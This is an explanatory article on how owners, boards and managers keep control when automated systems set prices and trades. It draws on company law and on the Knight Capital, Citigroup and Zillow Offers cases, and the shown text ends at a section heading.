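# Corporate control and shareholder oversight when automated systems make a firm's economic decisions

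## How owners, boards and managers control a firm

Corporate control is the power to decide what a company does, including what it sells, what it charges, what it buys and what risks it takes. In a large company with many owners, shareholders elect a board of directors, the board appoints and supervises executives, and the executives direct the staff. At the lower end of this chain, many firms have added automated decision systems, which choose actions with economic effect, such as a price, a trade, a purchase or a vote, without a person deciding each one. More recently, some firms have tried AI agents, which are systems built on a large language model that pursue a goal over many steps with tools such as email, payments and web search. Company law developed when people made all of these decisions. How well the powers it grants work when software makes the decisions depends on what those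 powers are and how often people can use them.

### Ownership without control

Adolf Berle, a law professor, and Gardiner Means, an economist, gave the classic account of companies whose owners do not run them. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*, Berle and Means (1932) wrote that individuals or small groups owned the typical nineteenth-century business and either managed it themselves or appointed its managers. Corporations with tens or even hundreds of thousands of owners had increasingly replaced it. In *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, Means (1931) had already sorted the 200 largest American corporations by type of control, from complete ownership to control by management. In *The Invention of Corporate Governance*, Ma and Shleifer (2025) credit the two men with the first systematic evidence because they listed the largest shareholders of big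 companies and showed that top managers often held only a trivial stake, though founders and their heirs are the usual exception.

Economists call the resulting difficulty a principal-agent problem. An agent decides on behalf of a principal, has interests of its own, and knows things that the principal does not. (These terms are much older than AI agents.) Adam Smith saw the problem in 1776, when he doubted that directors would watch over other people's money with the "anxious vigilance" of partners watching their own. Ma and Shleifer sort later complaints about managers into four kinds: they work too little, spend company money on their own comfort, expand the firm for the sake of size, or take its assets for themselves.

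The remedy for a manager's misuse of company money depends on how much she gains from it. A manager who spends a company dollar on a grander office may get only a few cents' worth of pleasure from it, so a modest shareholding or bonus can deter her. The same incentive is unlikely to stop a manager from pocketing the dollar, because she gains all of it. Berle and Means worried mostly about such theft and looked to the law for protection, whereas the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling, writing in 1976 about perks, relied on private remedies such as incentive pay, lenders and takeovers. Neither perks nor bonuses motivate a pricing program, but the people who choose, configure or sell it may have interests that differ from the shareholders'. A program can also pursue the wrong target because somebody specified it badly.

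### What shareholders can do

Owning shares does not give someone the right to run the business. In Delaware, a leading American state for incorporation, the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* puts the management of a company's business and affairs under its board, whose members must all be natural persons. A shareholder who dislikes a price the company sets or a purchase it makes cannot overrule the decision, but she can vote, sell her shares or sue.

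Shareholders vote about once a year. The Delaware Code's *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders* provides for an annual meeting to elect directors, and any shareholder can ask the Delaware Court of Chancery to order one if the company has set no date and 13 months pass. Each share normally carries one vote, which its holder may authorise someone else to cast as a proxy vote. By default the candidates with the most votes win, so an unopposed candidate needs hardly any. But Spencer Stuart (2025), a recruitment firm that surveys the boards of the S&P 500 index of large American companies, found that 88% of these companies require a director who fails to win a majority to offer to resign, although the board can generally decline the offer. Directors stand for election every year at 89% of the companies and every three years at the rest.

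Shareholders can also remove a director between elections with a majority of the shares, but they normally have to show cause if the directors' terms are staggered. They may also have to wait for a meeting, because many public companies let only the board call a special meeting (Zeberkiewicz and Shaner, 2020).

Shareholders seldom vote against directors. Median support for directors stayed between 97% and just over 98% in every year from 2021 to 2025, according to ISS-Corporate's *2025 U.S. Governance Post-Season Review* (2025). This support could equally reflect satisfaction or inattention. Shareholders can also put their own proposals on the ballot, but EY Center for Board Matters (2026) counted only around 300 that reached a vote at S&P 500 companies by late July 2026, 43% below the 2024 level.

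A shareholder can sell shares in seconds on any trading day. Selling doesn't itself change the company's decisions, but heavy selling lowers the share price, and a low price can attract a buyer who replaces the management. This threat has sometimes been serious. Ma and Shleifer report that 143 Fortune 500 companies lost their independence during the takeover boom of the 1980s.

Shareholders can sue after the damage is done. In a derivative suit, they sue in the company's name, usually against its own directors or officers, and any money recovered goes to the company. In a securities class action, investors sue on their own behalf, claiming that false or misleading statements caused their losses. They have no such claim over a bad decision that the company disclosed honestly.

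The business judgment rule protects directors against much of this. Courts presume that directors who made a business decision informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that the decision served the company. Unless the plaintiff overcomes that presumption, the court does not consider whether the decision was wise. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141*, a teaching text, traces the presumption to the same statutory sentence that gives management to the board. When directors are not making a decision, the duty of oversight requires them to try in good faith to have a reporting system and to act on its warnings. A board that studies a pricing system before buying it therefore benefits from the presumption even if the system loses money. If the directors ignore reports of trouble, they face an oversight claim, which Delaware courts make hard to win.

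### What boards and executives can do

A board has much stronger powers over executives than shareholders have over the board. Directors can typically appoint and dismiss the chief executive, set her pay, approve budgets, demand reports and reserve large decisions for themselves. They use these powers periodically. Spencer Stuart found that S&P 500 boards met 7.1 times on average in 2025, down from 8.1 in 2015, and that about a third met five times or fewer. Korn Ferry's *Meeting Less, Talking More?* reports a worry that boards would meet even less often if companies moved from quarterly to half-yearly reporting. Directors depend on someone to tell them about an emergency, but they can then act before the next scheduled meeting. Delaware law lets them meet by telephone, or act without a meeting if all of them consent in writing.

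Directors' knowledge is the weaker point. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and suitably chosen experts, and a board could hardly work otherwise. So directors mostly know about a system what managers choose to tell them. In *The Board Monitoring Function*, Kourabas and Tsang (2025) list time, information and board composition as the recognised limits on a board's monitoring. They think AI could ease those limits, with individual directors still responsible for the board's decisions.

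Dismissal is an imprecise way to control a chief executive. The Conference Board's *CEO Departures Are Rising, Even at Strong-Performing Companies* reports a 14% departure rate for chief executives in the worst-performing quarter of the companies it covers, only modestly above the rate in the comparison group. That figure includes all departures, not just dismissals.

Executives are closer to the work and can instruct, overrule, move or begin to dismiss an employee on any working day. With software, they choose the target, the data and the limits, such as a minimum price, and decide who may change the settings or switch the system off. They have to do most of this in advance. An employee may query an instruction that looks absurd, but a pricing program carries it out unless someone has built in a check.

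### Formal and real authority

The people with the legal right to make a decision may therefore not be the ones who effectively make it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and the effective control over decisions real authority. They open with the example of a corporation, where shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose. None of this breaks any rules. A superior can always reverse a subordinate's decision, but she will hold back if the subordinate knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things. Real authority thus tends to go to whoever has the information, and it shifts to subordinates when the superior has too much to review or too little time, as is usually the case for anyone supervising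 fast software.

### Four questions about a decision

In a corner shop the owner has the right to set the price of milk, sets it, sees what sells and can change the label within a minute. In a larger firm these abilities belong to different people, and four questions separate them:

- Who had the right to decide?
- Who in fact decided?
- Who could see what was happening?
- Who could stop it in time?

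Suppose a retailer sells 10,000 products, its software resets every price each hour, day and night, and its board meets once a quarter. In the roughly 91 days between board meetings, the software completes 2,184 rounds of pricing and sets almost 22 million individual prices. Between annual shareholder meetings, it completes 8,760 rounds. Even if the board met as often as the average S&P 500 board, the software would complete more than 1,200 rounds between meetings.

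A board's oversight of pricing depends on whether the people to whom it delegated pricing still control it. A large number of automated decisions is weak evidence on its own that they have lost control. Boards did not set shelf prices before software either, and a chain of shops with human managers also makes a vast number of small decisions in a quarter.

At this retailer, the board has the right to set prices and has delegated it, through the executives, to a pricing manager. The software has no formal authority, but it sets each price, following a target and limits that people chose, perhaps years ago and perhaps at an outside supplier. The pricing manager can see individual prices, the directors see a quarterly profit margin, and shareholders see less than the directors do. Because the margin averages 22 million prices, a few thousand absurd ones can easily go unnoticed by the board.

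Suppose that at 6 p.m. on a Friday the software misreads a file of supplier costs and begins selling some goods at a loss of $1,000 an hour. If the pricing manager notices at 9 a.m. on Monday, the error has cost $63,000. If it is discovered only at a board meeting a quarter later, it has cost almost $2.2 million. The person best placed to stop it over the weekend is the on-call engineer with permission to switch the system off, whom no shareholder has heard of and the directors may never have met. Monday is probably soon enough when the loss is $1,000 an hour, but at $1 million an hour only an automatic limit or a person already watching could stop it in time.

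### Three degrees of delegation

A manager's control in practice also depends on how the firm uses the software's output. The system may give advice, act unless a person overrides it (replaces its output with another decision), or act alone. The manager's formal authority can be the same in all three cases.

| Arrangement at the retailer | If no person does anything | Who in fact sets the price | When a person can stop a wrong price |
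|---|---|---|---|
| The system advises | The old price stays | The manager, if she examines the advice | Before customers see it |
| The system acts unless overridden | The new price takes effect | The software, except where the manager steps in | Before customers see it, if the review period is long enough |
| The system acts alone | The new price takes effect | The software, within limits that people set earlier | Only afterwards, by changing the limits or switching the system off |

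A firm's description of its own arrangement can mislead. Suppose the retailer says that its software only advises and that the manager must approve every price. At ten seconds a price, she would need nearly 28 hours to check 10,000 prices, but a new list arrives every hour. To keep up, she would need 27 colleagues working alongside her around the clock. Without them, she will approve the list mostly unread, and the software will in effect set the prices even though she signs off on them.

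Usually, the firm shows her only the exceptions, such as prices that change by more than 10%. If 1% of prices qualify, she has 100 to look at each hour and can spend half a minute on each, which is enough to actually review them. The other 9,900 take effect without her review, so whoever chose the threshold has decided which mistakes she can catch. For example, a price that falls by 2% an hour never appears on her list, even though it falls by more than a third in a day.

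## Knight Capital in 2012: losses faster than anyone could intervene

Knight Capital was one of the largest share-trading firms in the United States when a software error almost bankrupted it on 1 August 2012. It traded for itself and for customers, and accounted for about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. In about 45 minutes that morning, its software traded more than 397 million shares, nearly all of them by mistake, and Knight lost over $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

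### A retired function on one server

The system at fault, SMARS, was a router that received "parent" orders from other parts of Knight's platform and split them into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to exchanges and other venues. The New York Stock Exchange was due to start a new program for retail orders on 1 August, and Knight wrote code so that its customers could take part. Knight intended this code to replace Power Peg, an old function it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code also reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order that had once switched Power Peg on. Once Power Peg was gone, the flag would switch on the new code.

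Power Peg originally had a safeguard that counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders when the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the count to an earlier point in the router's code, which disabled the safeguard, and did not retest Power Peg.

Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July. A technician failed to copy it to one of the router's eight servers. No one else checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. The flag now switched on the new code on seven servers but still switched on Power Peg on the eighth.

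Signs of the fault appeared before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. Some customers had sent orders for the early session, and from about 8:01 a.m. these triggered automated emails to a group of Knight staff that named SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". An internal system sent 97 of these emails before the opening. Knight had not designed them as alerts, staff generally didn't read them as they came in, and nobody acted on them. The firm had nearly an hour and a half to find the fault at little cost.

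### Forty-five minutes of trading

When the market opened, orders with the reused flag reached the eighth server, which kept sending out child orders regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of the firm's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but it did not pass this information to the router. Power Peg turned 212 small customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In 74 others, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and would have to buy back.

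A loss of $460 million over 45 minutes comes to $10.2 million a minute, or about $170,000 a second. Popper (2012), writing in the New York Times the next day, calculated about $10 million a minute from Knight's first estimate of $440 million. Both figures are averages calculated afterwards. Nobody at Knight could have seen the final loss on a screen at 9:40, because it depended on the prices at which the firm later sold the shares.

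When the market opened, senior staff noticed a large volume of positions building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order. If the positions grew at an even pace, they passed $2 million within the first second. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new positions came from.

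Knight had no procedure for such an emergency, so its technology team searched for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. At one point the team took the natural step of undoing the latest change, removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. The old function was still on those servers, and further customer orders then triggered it there as well.

Knight's board had the right to decide how the firm traded and had delegated that right in the usual way. But that morning, a function that nobody at Knight had chosen to run determined what the firm bought. Senior staff could see the positions but not their cause, and the engineers who could have disconnected the router had no instructions about when to do it.

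### What the error cost the owners

Knight's trading loss exceeded both its cash at the end of June ($365 million) and its market value on 3 August ($398 million), according to Financial Advisor's *Knight Capital Ducks Insolvency With $400 Million Investment*. The shares had fallen 61% in a week. On those figures, shareholders had lost about $620 million on paper, considerably more than the trading loss. Customers and trading partners had also lost confidence in the firm, and without new money it might not have been able to keep operating.

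On Monday 6 August, Knight Capital Group (2012) announced that a group of investors had put in $400 million in exchange for preferred stock convertible into about 267 million common shares, at $1.50 each. Knight signed and completed the deal on the same day, which left existing shareholders no time to vote on it. A Bloomberg report in Financial Planning put the new investors' stake after conversion at about 73%, which would reduce an existing 1% holding to about 0.27%.

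The terms were harsh for existing shareholders. If 267 million new shares made up a 73% stake, there were about 99 million old ones. Each old share was worth roughly $4 on the Friday before the rescue and roughly $10 before the error. But the investors were bargaining with a firm that analysts thought might go bankrupt, which could have left the old shareholders with nothing. Knight's management fared better, and the chief executive, Thomas Joyce, told Reuters that the new investors supported him and his team. Arab News carried the Reuters report as *Knight Capital gets $400 million rescue* (2012).

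The investors who supplied the money also gained voting power, and Knight agreed to add three directors to its board. By the time Knight called a special shareholders' meeting for December 2012, the investors' unconverted preferred stock represented 183 million shares, compared with 173 million common shares (Knight Capital Group, 2012).

That same month Getco, a rival trading firm that had joined the rescue, agreed to buy Knight. Shareholders could choose $3.75 in cash or one share in a new holding company, according to the Associated Press' *Getco buying Knight Capital in cash and stock deal* (2012). The cash offer was two and a half times what the rescuers had paid four months earlier, but only a little over a third of the share price before the error. Shareholders approved the merger on 25 June 2013 and it took effect on 1 July, according to MIAX's exchange notice *Knight Capital Group,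 Inc. (Election Merger)* (2013). Some shareholders sued, alleging an "unfair sales process" and an "unfair price", according to a company *Form 8-K*. The owners could therefore vote on the firm's future and challenge its directors in court, but the vote came almost eleven months after the 45-minute error that led to the sale.

### Controls that have to exist beforehand

Neither the shareholders nor the directors could have stopped the router that morning. Even if the board had met by telephone at once, the firm would have lost $102 million, at the average rate, during a ten-minute explanation of the problem. A board can usefully act only before such an event, by insisting on automatic limits, settling who may disconnect a system and when, and having somebody check that the arrangements work.

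Speed does not excuse all of Knight's losses, because an engineer with an off switch and permission to use it could have intervened well within the 45 minutes. At the average rate of loss, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have limited the total to about $51 million. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, and that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the event.

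The two controls that matter most here are pre-trade limits and kill switches. A pre-trade limit automatically blocks an order before it reaches the market if the order would break a set bound, such as a maximum price, a maximum size or a ceiling on the firm's total exposure. It works as fast as the trading software. A kill switch lets a person cancel all of a firm's unfilled orders at once. It works even for faults that nobody foresaw, but only after someone has noticed them, and it cannot reverse completed trades.

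American law already required pre-trade limits under Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which the SEC had adopted in November 2010. The rule (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls reasonably designed to reject orders that would take the firm or a customer past a pre-set credit or capital threshold. The controls must also catch orders that exceed sensible prices or sizes or that look like duplicates. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

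Knight's chief executive signed such a certificate in March 2012, less than five months before the error. Because of a drafting mistake that he did not notice, it stated only that Knight had "processes" for complying. Correct wording would not have changed what happened in August, since he and the eight senior employees who had signed supporting certificates all believed that the controls were adequate. Compliance staff had largely listed the existing controls and confirmed that they functioned, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally quoted prices based on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but did not check whether other systems could send mistaken orders.

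A certificate gives one named person a reason to ask questions, but that person can learn only what the underlying reviews examined. The broker keeps the certificate in its own records, where shareholders don't see it, and the rule gives the board no part in the process. Company law separately determines whether directors who never ask about such controls breach their duty of oversight. In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss, and it fell on a company whose original shareholders had already lost money because of the error.

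The European Union's counterpart is RTS 6, a technical standard under MiFID II, its main law on investment firms and trading venues. The standard, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016), is more specific about staff than the American rule. A firm must employ enough people who understand its trading systems, algorithms and strategies. Compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the algorithms operate, and must always be able to use the kill switch or reach whoever controls it. Risk and compliance staff must also have enough authority to challenge the traders. A firm that buys its software from a supplier remains fully responsible for it.

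The two sets of rules address the failures at Knight as follows.

| Failure at Knight | Rule 15c3-5 | RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody checked the installation of new code | Requires controls "reasonably designed" to manage risk, without mentioning software changes | A designated person reviews every material change beforehand |
| The router repeated orders that were already full | The broker rejects orders that look like duplicates | The system switches itself off after a set number of repeated executions |
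| Positions grew without a ceiling | The broker rejects orders that would breach a capital threshold | The firm blocks orders that threaten its own risk thresholds |
| Staff left the router connected | Does not name a kill switch | The firm can cancel all unfilled orders at once, and monitoring systems raise alerts within five seconds |

The European list would have suited Knight's accident well, partly because regulators wrote it afterwards. Knight broke the rule that already applied to it, so more detailed rules might not have saved the firm. Limits on size and speed also do little about faults in investment models, such as those at AXA Rosenberg and Two Sigma, where each trade can look ordinary.

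### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

A later accident happened at a firm that had many more of these controls. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units of an index instead of the field for dollars, which created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial markets, traced the basket through the bank's systems in its *Final Notice* (2024).

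The trader checked the value of the basket, but a price feed was down and the software had substituted a price of minus 1, so the screen showed minus 58 million, which looked right. A box then appeared with 711 warnings, only the first 18 visible without scrolling. They covered both hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and soft blocks, which a trader can. The soft warning about the basket's total size did not give the total, again because data was missing. The trader overrode all the soft blocks at once without reading the whole list, then clicked "OK" on a final box that showed a total of about $196 billion.

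The hard blocks had by then removed $248 billion of the basket. Citigroup's trading system rejected another $7 billion and began processing the remaining $189 billion, but its automatic controls suspended $163 billion of that. The system was also instructed to spread the sales over the whole day, so it offered only small slices at a time. After about ten minutes the trader noticed a strange exposure on a risk screen, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled what was left. Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 0.3% of the basket, and lost $48 million. Several European share indices dropped sharply for a few minutes.

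Automatic controls stopped about 94% of the basket, while the staff monitoring trades stopped none of it. One desk, covering for colleagues on leave, did not pass on 284 alerts about very large orders. A second team's software filtered out most of the alerts, and the team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the trade. The trader had two chances to stop the basket before it reached the market, but the 711 warnings appeared in one box, with a single button to dismiss the soft ones. That design encourages people to approve trades without reading the warnings, much as a pricing manager approves a list she has no time to read.

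The controls that worked were less effective than they could have been. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, with a limit of $4 billion by 2022. Citigroup had not introduced the block in London, where it would have cancelled the entire trade. Another control suspended trading in a stock when its price moved too far. Staff had loosened its threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020, and nobody reviewed the change until after the accident. Because a preset limit reflects conditions at the time it was set, someone has to be responsible for revisiting it.

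Citigroup's managers had plenty of warning. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the financial soundness of British banks and large investment firms, stated in its own *Final Notice* (2024) that both it and the firm's internal risk and compliance staff had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018. The two regulators fined the firm a total of £61.6 million. Citigroup could absorb the loss and the fines, and its shareholders suffered far less dilution than Knight's.

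### What the FCA found in 2025

In August 2025, the FCA published its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*, which covered ten principal trading firms (firms that trade with their own money) that had not had a public accident. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran the checks on an internal server, so an order that breached a limit could not leave the firm. Firms also introduced algorithms gradually, starting with small pilot trades that they watched closely.

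Most of the weaknesses concerned the people overseeing the controls. Some firms had not clearly recorded who was responsible for their limits. In others, compliance staff understood the algorithms or the controls too poorly to challenge the traders. Some firms that used algorithms from outside suppliers lacked a good understanding of how the suppliers had developed them. Some boards received no information about the deployment of algorithms. A board report would probably not have revealed that Knight had missed one server, but it could have prompted a director to ask who checked installations.

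The review's findings on limits are encouraging, but the evidence is incomplete. The FCA relied on the firms' self-assessments, supporting documents and meetings, and it mostly wrote of "some" firms without giving numbers. *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), its response to a freedom-of-information request, does give one figure. The FCA had used attestations, which are formal assurances from a firm, to make sure that two of the ten firms made the necessary improvements.

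## Zillow Offers: a home-buying algorithm and what shareholders were told

Zillow, which runs the most visited property website in the United States, lost hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021 on houses it had bought with the help of pricing software. Knight's router made millions of unwanted trades before anyone could find the fault, but Zillow bought houses over months, so its managers had time to review and change the prices. Investors later sued, alleging that Zillow had told them about better pricing models but not about its managers' changes to the prices.

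### How Zillow priced a house

Until 2018 Zillow earned most of its money from advertising and referral fees. In April of that year it launched Zillow Offers, which made owners a quick cash offer, repaired the house and resold it. According to Jaeger's *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), the filing in which the investors set out their case, Zillow reached a price in several steps:

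1. Software produced a "Zestimate", an estimate of what the house was worth that day.
2. Pricing analysts adjusted it, and other models forecast how long the house would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime. The result was the price at which Zillow expected to resell, and this became the initial offer.
3. A team inspected the house. Zillow subtracted the cost of repairs and made a final offer, and an owner who accepted could close the sale in as little as a week or as much as 90 days.

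From February 2021 the Zestimate itself served as the initial offer in some cities.

Zillow expected to earn its money from a transaction fee, like an estate agent's commission, and hardly anything from the resale. Jaeger cites a Wall Street Journal report that Zillow aimed for a profit of no more than 2%, so that owners would not feel cheated. Its finance chief, Allen Parker, told investors about a "guardrail" of 2 percentage points either way. With margins this thin, Zillow had to trade many homes, and the chief executive, Rich Barton, had set a goal of 5,000 a month.

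### What a small error costs

Suppose Zillow expects to resell a house for $400,000. It deducts $12,000 for repairs and a fee of $28,000, and pays the owner $360,000. The repairs cost $12,000 as expected, and interest, taxes, upkeep and selling costs come to $20,000 over four months. Zillow spends a total of $392,000 and makes $8,000, or 2% of the resale price.

If the house sells for 2% less than forecast, Zillow makes no profit. If it sells for 5% less, Zillow loses $12,000. A two-month delay, at $2,000 a month, would use up half the planned profit even if the house sold at the forecast price.

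Owners know their houses and can ask an estate agent for a second opinion, so they are more likely to accept an offer that is too high than one that is too low. Economists call this adverse selection. Because of it, pricing errors in both directions do not cancel out over thousands of houses, as they roughly would if owners accepted offers at random.

Suppose Zillow's software values 300 houses, each worth $400,000. It values 100 of them 5% too low, 100 correctly and 100 of them 5% too high, so its estimates are right on average. If 10 owners in the first group accept Zillow's offers, 30 in the second and 60 in the third, Zillow buys 100 houses that it has overvalued by an average of 2.5%, or $10,000 each, which is more than its planned profit per house.

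Zillow's estimates for the 200 houses it failed to buy were 1.25% too low on average, so those houses would give a very different impression. Zillow's executives pointed to such houses as evidence of accuracy. In February 2021 its chief analytics officer, Stan Humphries, said on Bloomberg television that when owners turned Zillow down and sold in the usual way, the price differed from Zillow's offer by less than 1%. Jeremy Wacksman, the chief operating officer, made a similar comparison in March. If Zillow's offers match the sale prices of the houses it failed to buy, they are probably too high for the houses it bought.

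A better test compares forecasts with resale prices for the houses the firm bought. In results announced in February 2021, Zillow reported that its average margin on resold homes was 6.68% before interest. But a buyer can overpay in a rising market and still make a profit, and Zillow acknowledged that rising house prices accounted for much of the improvement in its margin.

### From too few houses to too many

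At the start of 2021, house prices were rising faster than Zillow's software predicted, so its offers were too low and owners refused them. It bought only 1,856 homes in the first quarter and was falling behind its main rival, Opendoor. Purchases then rose to 3,805 in the second quarter and 9,680 in the third, about 105 a day. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow resold 3,032 homes in the third quarter.

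A firm that buys 105 houses a day and takes four months to resell each one will have bought more than 12,000 others before it learns what the first one sells for. The holding time exposes the firm to falling prices and also delays the evidence that it is overpaying.

On 18 October Zillow said it would buy no more homes that year and blamed a backlog of renovations and a shortage of labour. Two weeks later analysts at KeyBanc, an investment bank, reported that Zillow had listed 66% of its homes for less than it had paid. Bloomberg then reported that Zillow wanted to sell about 7,000 homes for roughly $2.8 billion.

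Zillow announced the closure of Zillow Offers on 2 November. In its third-quarter results, Zillow Group (2021) wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million because it had bought homes for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had not finished buying. The home-buying business lost $421 million before tax in the third quarter, including the write-down, according to Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program*. Zillow also said it would cut a quarter of its workforce, or about 1,600 jobs. Its shares fell 32% in two days, according to Stempel's *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action* (2026).

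Zillow held around 9,800 homes at the time and had contracts to buy 8,200 more, according to Wall Street Journal figures that RISMedia (2021) cited. The write-down comes to about $31,000 for each home Zillow held. Bloomberg's figures imply an average price of $400,000, so the company had overvalued its houses by very roughly 8%, several times its target margin.

Barton said that house prices were far harder to forecast than Zillow had expected. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* quotes the company as also saying that making the business big enough to be consistently profitable would take too much capital and make earnings too volatile. Unlike Knight, Zillow could afford to stop, because it had $3.2 billion in cash and investments at the end of September.

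### Who raised the offers

Jeremy Jaeger, the investor who leads the lawsuit, blames the losses largely on Zillow's managers, citing former employees and press investigations. He alleges that in the spring of 2021 managers began "Project Ketchup", named for the aim of catching up with Opendoor, and added "overlays", automatic increases of up to 7%, to the prices that the software and the analysts had reached.

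Managers also allegedly shortened the list of repairs for each house and cut contractors' rates. Final offers rose because Zillow subtracted less for repairs, but contractors began to refuse the work and unsold houses piled up. Some employees warned in meetings and on the company's messaging system that Zillow was paying too much. According to the Wall Street Journal report that Jaeger relies on, managers did little in response or replied that the model was working as intended.

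On the $400,000 house, a 7% overlay adds $28,000 to the offer. If the software's forecast is right, Zillow loses $20,000 instead of making $8,000. If the market rises 7% more than forecast, the house sells for $428,000 and Zillow makes its planned $8,000. Raising the software's prices was therefore a bet that its forecasts were still too low.

Zillow describes its changes similarly. In Zillow Group's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which asks the Supreme Court to hear the case, its lawyers wrote that the company made adjustments early on to avoid offering owners too little, and that those adjustments overshot when price growth slowed sharply in the summer of 2021. Zillow and Jaeger agree that people changed the prices, but disagree about why and about what Zillow should have told investors.

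An overlay is an unusual kind of override because the software applies a manager's single decision to thousands of offers, without the manager reviewing each house. From outside, the resulting offers look like the algorithm's work. Zillow's write-down combines the effects of bad forecasts and overlays, so the published total doesn't show how much each contributed.

### What the investors claim and what the courts decided

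Jaeger's case, filed as *Barua v. Zillow Group* in the federal court in Seattle, concerns what Zillow said in August and September 2021. By then its purchases had more than doubled in a quarter, which Zillow credited to better pricing models, including a new version of the Zestimate, and strong demand from owners. Jaeger argues that the overlays were the real cause and that Zillow misled investors by not mentioning them. He makes a similar claim about lower renovation costs, which Zillow attributed to "durable" improvements in its operations.

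Zillow Group answered in its *Reply Brief for Petitioners* (2026) that its models had improved and that it had never promised perfect forecasts. Both sides could be right about the models, because a company can improve its software and also override it. An investor who hears only about the improvement may trust the software too much.

In December 2022, Judge Thomas Zilly dismissed the claim about one forward-looking exchange between Wacksman and an analyst but let the rest of the case proceed, according to Law Street Media's *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed*. In August 2024, he allowed Jaeger to represent everyone who bought Zillow's listed shares between 5 August and 2 November 2021 and lost money because of the alleged misstatements.

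Zillow appealed that second ruling. Investors in such a case do not each have to prove that they relied on a false statement, because courts presume that a share price reflects what the company has told the public. The company can rebut this presumption by showing that its statements did not affect the price. Zillow's shares had barely moved when it made the statements. Jaeger replied that the statements had kept the price from falling, and that the drop in the autumn showed by how much.

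Zillow's lawyers objected that the announcements behind the drop in the share price did not mention overlays, which the company revealed only on 9 and 17 November, after the period the lawsuit covers. They also argued that most or all of the drop reflected the closure of a major business. They added that analysts had reported on seven earlier occasions that Zillow could not forecast prices accurately, and that the shares had not reacted.

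The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Jaeger in September 2025. In an opinion reprinted in Zillow Group's *Appendix* (2026), the court held that the announcements revealed new information about the extent of Zillow's pricing troubles and suggested that earlier statements may have obscured them, so the case could continue as a class action. Zillow's objection still limits what can be inferred from the fall in the share price, because investors learned of the overpayment, the losses and the closure within days, and the fall does not show how they would have reacted to the overlays alone.

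The docket for *Zillow Group, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Jeremy Jaeger* (2026) shows that the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 5 October 2026. Just over three weeks later, Zillow agreed to settle for $212.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. A judge still has to approve the settlement. If he does, the trial he had set for September 2027 will not take place, and no court will decide whether Zillow misled its investors.

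Insurance should cover about $48 million. Zillow Group (2026) reported the remaining $165 million or so as a cost in the results it published in November, more than its $158 million net loss for the quarter. In effect, today's shareholders are compensating people who bought shares in a three-month period five years ago, after lawyers' fees. Wacksman, one of three executives Jaeger sued alongside the company, is now its chief executive.

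Many shareholders could only sue or sell, because about three-quarters of Zillow's listed shares carried no votes. Barton and his co-founder, Lloyd Frink, owned all of a separate, unlisted class.

### What outsiders could have noticed

Investors who followed Zillow's results in August 2021 could see that its home purchases had doubled. They couldn't tell from that number alone whether Zillow's offers had become more accurate or more generous, because owners accept more often in both cases. The gap between homes bought and homes sold in the third quarter was a much clearer warning, but Zillow published it on the day it closed the business.

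Anyone could estimate how badly Zillow was doing by comparing the asking prices in its property listings with what it had paid, and KeyBanc did so before the company announced its losses. Zillow argued in court that this information was no longer new by then, but the Ninth Circuit accepted that few investors had known of it or could easily have found it.

Earnings calls would have been the natural place to ask about the model's accuracy and about overrides, and the answers would have been more useful to investors than the new model's name. When a firm says its pricing model has improved, an analyst can ask which houses it used to measure accuracy and whether it buys at the model's price. She can also ask how often people change that price, in which direction, and who approves the changes.

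Companies have some good reasons to say little. If owners had known that Zillow would add 7%, many would have held out for it, and Opendoor would have learned how aggressively Zillow was bidding. American securities law does not oblige a company to publish its pricing methods, but it forbids statements that mislead by leaving out an important fact, and Jaeger built his case on that rule. Zillow could have kept the percentage private and still said that managers were raising the model's prices to win more homes.

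### When people do the work that investors think is automated

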